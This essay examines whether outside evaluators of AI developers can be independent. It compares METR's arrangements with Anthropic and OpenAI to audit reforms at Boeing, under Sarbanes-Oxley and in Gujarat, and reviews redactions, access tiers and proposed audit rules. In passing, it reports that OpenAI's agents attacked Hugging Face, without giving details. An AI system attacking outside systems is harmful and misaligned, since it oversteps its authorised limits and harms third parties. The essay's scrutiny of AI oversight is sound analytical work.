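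The survey does not show that pressure caused anyone to approve a flawed part, and employees may have had different ideas of what counts as undue pressure. But a manager who looked only for bonuses linked to certification would have missed the problem, because these employees' whole careers depended on Boeing. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each employee chosen for this work and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with it, though Boeing still pays the employees. An AI law that let developers' own testers certify models for a regulator would need similar protections from the start.

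### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed for accountants

US rules for financial auditors fall between Gujarat's old system and its new one. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Until then, managers could in practice hire and dismiss the firm that checked their company's accounts, and the accounting profession largely policed itself.

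The act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. It barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, because a firm might approve doubtful accounts to protect a larger consulting contract. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over to another partner after five years. A firm also can't audit a company if someone who had worked on that audit left the firm to become the company's finance chief within the past year.

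A new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Of the act's changes, this one is most like the repeat readings in Gujarat.

Companies still pay their outside auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. Gujarat already limited plants to three years with one audit firm, yet auditors there still filed false reports. When the three years ended, a plant could choose another firm with a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

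The insurer can adopt most of these changes without waiting for a law. Its board could choose the consultancy, sign a three-year contract that executives cannot cancel, and bar the consultancy from selling the company other services. A consultancy guaranteed three years of work has less reason to soften its first report, though it may become more cautious about criticizing the company in the third, when the contract is up for renewal.

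### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have so far negotiated their own agreements with outside evaluators. METR has worked under three such agreements in 2026. In August, METR and Redwood Research published a review of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. From August to October, METR studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be embedded in the company as evaluators.

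| Question | OpenAI incident review | Study of research at Anthropic | Embedded team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee | METR took no fee, but used Anthropic's models free | METR takes no fee |
| Who grants access? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What can the company remove from the report? | Non-public information | Any non-public information | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand |
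| Who publishes? | METR and Redwood | METR | METR, with no veto for Anthropic |
| Who can stop a release? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The developer controls the first and third steps in every column, and METR cannot stop a release under any of these agreements. The main improvement is in the rules on what the company may remove. The payment terms are also unusual. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it does not accept compensation for this work, though it does accept access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. The agents in Moore and colleagues' valuation experiments became biased even when they earned a flat fee, so the lack of a fee does not prove that METR is independent.

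These agreements are still more formal than earlier ones. In the post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its earlier tests for OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements with commitments on access.

The agreements were hard to negotiate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have editorial independence. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of the talks.

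Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and that the evaluators it had previously worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Both replies could be true even if the companies bargain hard over what counts as confidential.

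### Anthropic's three tiers

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers through which Anthropic gives evaluators more access and more freedom to publish as they move up.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
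| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much as in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is also working with Anthropic, but in October the two were still settling the details of access and reporting.

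A company that decides which reports are published can make itself look safer without changing any of them. Suppose first-tier evaluators write ten reports, four of them unfavourable, and the company approves all the favourable ones and half of the others. Readers will see eight reports, and the unfavourable share will have fallen from 40% to 25%. There is no evidence that Anthropic has blocked a report. Readers could rule this out more easily if Anthropic published a list of every review it commissions, including those it does not approve.

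Reviewers also have a stake in being promoted to a higher tier. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Waiting is reasonable, because Anthropic needs to learn whether a new partner can keep secrets and understands the models. But the prospect of promotion gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic satisfied, like an auditor who wants next year's contract. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing the criteria for promotion and letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust apply them. The Trust already approves the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports.

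In the third tier, permitted redactions include customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a useful deterrent to excessive secrecy, but its effectiveness depends on METR's willingness to criticize a company whose permission it needs for continued access.

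Anthropic also expects its evaluators to be financially independent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives two examples of what this means: holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it. That condition would be hard to reconcile with paying a commercial evaluator such as Faculty, unless Anthropic treats a fee differently from funding.

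### A report that readers cannot check

METR published its study of Anthropic's research on 5 November. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, although it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

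Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as METR disclosed at the top of the report. In his blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and he suggests that Congress ask for it. Anthropic also withheld a few items from METR itself because it considered them too sensitive.

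Readers can check only part of the argument because some of the evidence was removed. The public evidence relies heavily on Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark, which have been growing at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. That figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores. Readers who doubt METR's conclusion cannot examine the removed evidence to see why METR settled on a figure near two.

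Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. The second reason is a strong one, because a safety report that helped every laboratory speed up would harm the people it was meant to protect. But both reasons favour removing the same passages, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. A regulator or a few outside experts bound to secrecy could read the full version and say whether the removed evidence supports METR's conclusion.

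McCandlish also said that the study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began well before it. The wide redactions are therefore not evidence that Anthropic has broken the narrower terms it announced in October. The first report from the embedded team will be a better test of those terms.

The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have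 told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which Anthropic's staff have a reason to place a little further away.

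### Six people, old friends and access that can end

Several critics doubt that six people can oversee Anthropic's staff of about 5,300. Anthropic compared the six to resident bank examiners, but in comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that large banks have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He predicted that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with documents and would miss problems in the areas they never reach. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement and hoped other developers would copy it.

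A small team that chooses its own sample can find common faults, but it would usually miss rare ones. Krell's objection is therefore most serious for rare mistakes with terrible consequences, which matter most at a frontier developer. The evaluators could respond by examining every decision in the most dangerous category and sampling the rest.

Social ties are another concern. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, for which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. People who worry about AI risk form a small community, and many evaluators and developers' safety staff have worked or studied together. Accountants would call this a familiarity threat. These ties don't show that METR has softened a finding, and an evaluator without them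 might know too little about the models to find problems.

METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, concluding that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the section's argument and a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, including the survey's small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator, so METR evidently did not lose its place by criticising the company.

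This is only one case, and Anthropic could be generous at little risk to itself. The finding that its research has doubled in speed is alarming for safety, but it may also impress investors, and it supports Amodei's public argument that AI companies should slow down together. A harder test would be a report that a model almost ready for sale is too dangerous to release.

The most serious weakness is that developers can end auditors' access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, even if no one says so, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood acknowledged a related pressure after reviewing the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They had planned a two-day visit, but the work took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

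According to The Indian Express, METR and Redwood then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

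Their aim was reasonable, since a harsh report that ended all outside reviews could leave the public worse off. But wanting to keep their access gave them the same kind of stake that an auditor has in next year's contract. Few evaluators admit this so openly. The conflict will probably affect a report's emphasis before it affects the facts, so the data deserve more attention than the wording.

Some measures that developers have discussed would make evaluators more dependent on the companies that pay them. One would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, so that they can't carry secrets to a rival. An evaluator with only one client would lose all its work if that client objected to a report, whereas an evaluator with three clients would lose a third. A cooling-off period for individual staff would protect secrets while leaving the organisation free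 to work elsewhere.

Another proposal would have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work. Staff interviewed under observation would find it hard to criticise their managers, especially after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute involving contacts with METR. METR has proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter in which evaluators ask for control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

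### Rules for independent AI auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed rules for the independence of auditors at frontier developers. Auditors and developers would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming that the developer had passed its own tests.

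The developer could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions. The public might see only a redacted report, while the board and in some cases a regulator would see it in full. That would ease the problem with METR's November study, in which the removed evidence reached nobody outside METR and Anthropic who could vouch for it publicly.

They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the accounting board that Sarbanes-Oxley created and able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their scale of four assurance levels shows how far readers can trust a report. At the lower levels, the auditor relies largely on what the company provides, while at the highest she can rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI, and the second as an early goal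 for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

The proposal is less definite about payment. Brundage and colleagues want people to urgently explore alternatives to payment by the audited company, but they do not make any particular one a condition. The arrangement in Gujarat is a possible starting point. Developers could pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to assign evaluators for fixed terms. Because so few organisations can do the work, the body should match evaluators to models by skill instead of drawing lots, and let a developer object only to a specific conflict. It should also pay a second evaluator to repeat some of the tests. Nobody has tried this for AI, and the body would need protection from developers that threatened to stop paying.

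Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles well, but stricter audit requirements would bring their employers more work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such organisations, is in the same position. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside assessments.

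### When the audited companies help to write the rules

Developers who negotiate these contracts also help set the rules for everyone else, because lawmakers often copy existing practice. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers and assessors agree on scope and access before testing. Assessors would disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, while developers would protect sensitive information. Agreeing on scope prevents confusion and wasted effort, but it also gives the developer a say in which questions the assessor asks. An assessor who controls her findings can still do little about questions the contract excludes.

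The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, left independent evaluation almost entirely to the companies. The accord lists it as one of four safety measures, but the one-page text contains no rules on how the reviews should work. A signatory could choose a friendly evaluator, pay it, limit what it sees and approve its report without breaking the accord. Critics can quote Trump's description of the document as "morally binding", but it gives evaluators no right to enter a company's buildings.

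As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them. Enrolment resembles the certificates that Gujarat's auditors already held. Another California bill, SB 813, would in its original form let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and give developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage.

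That defence would make a certificate very valuable. If several bodies could grant one and developers could choose between them, each body would have a reason to become known as the most lenient. Supporters of such schemes can answer that private bodies would adapt to new technology faster than a government agency, and that the attorney general could withdraw the designation from a lax body. That threat would have to be credible. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power over its auditors, and false reports were still common.

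A developer that offers lawmakers a draft audit law can tell them useful things, such as which records exist and which tests take months. It also gains if the final text lets it pick the auditor or define confidential information. Lawmakers can use its technical advice and still have someone with no product to release write those clauses. The Gujarat plants were already legally required to hire a certified auditor every year, with penalties for false reports, yet 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.
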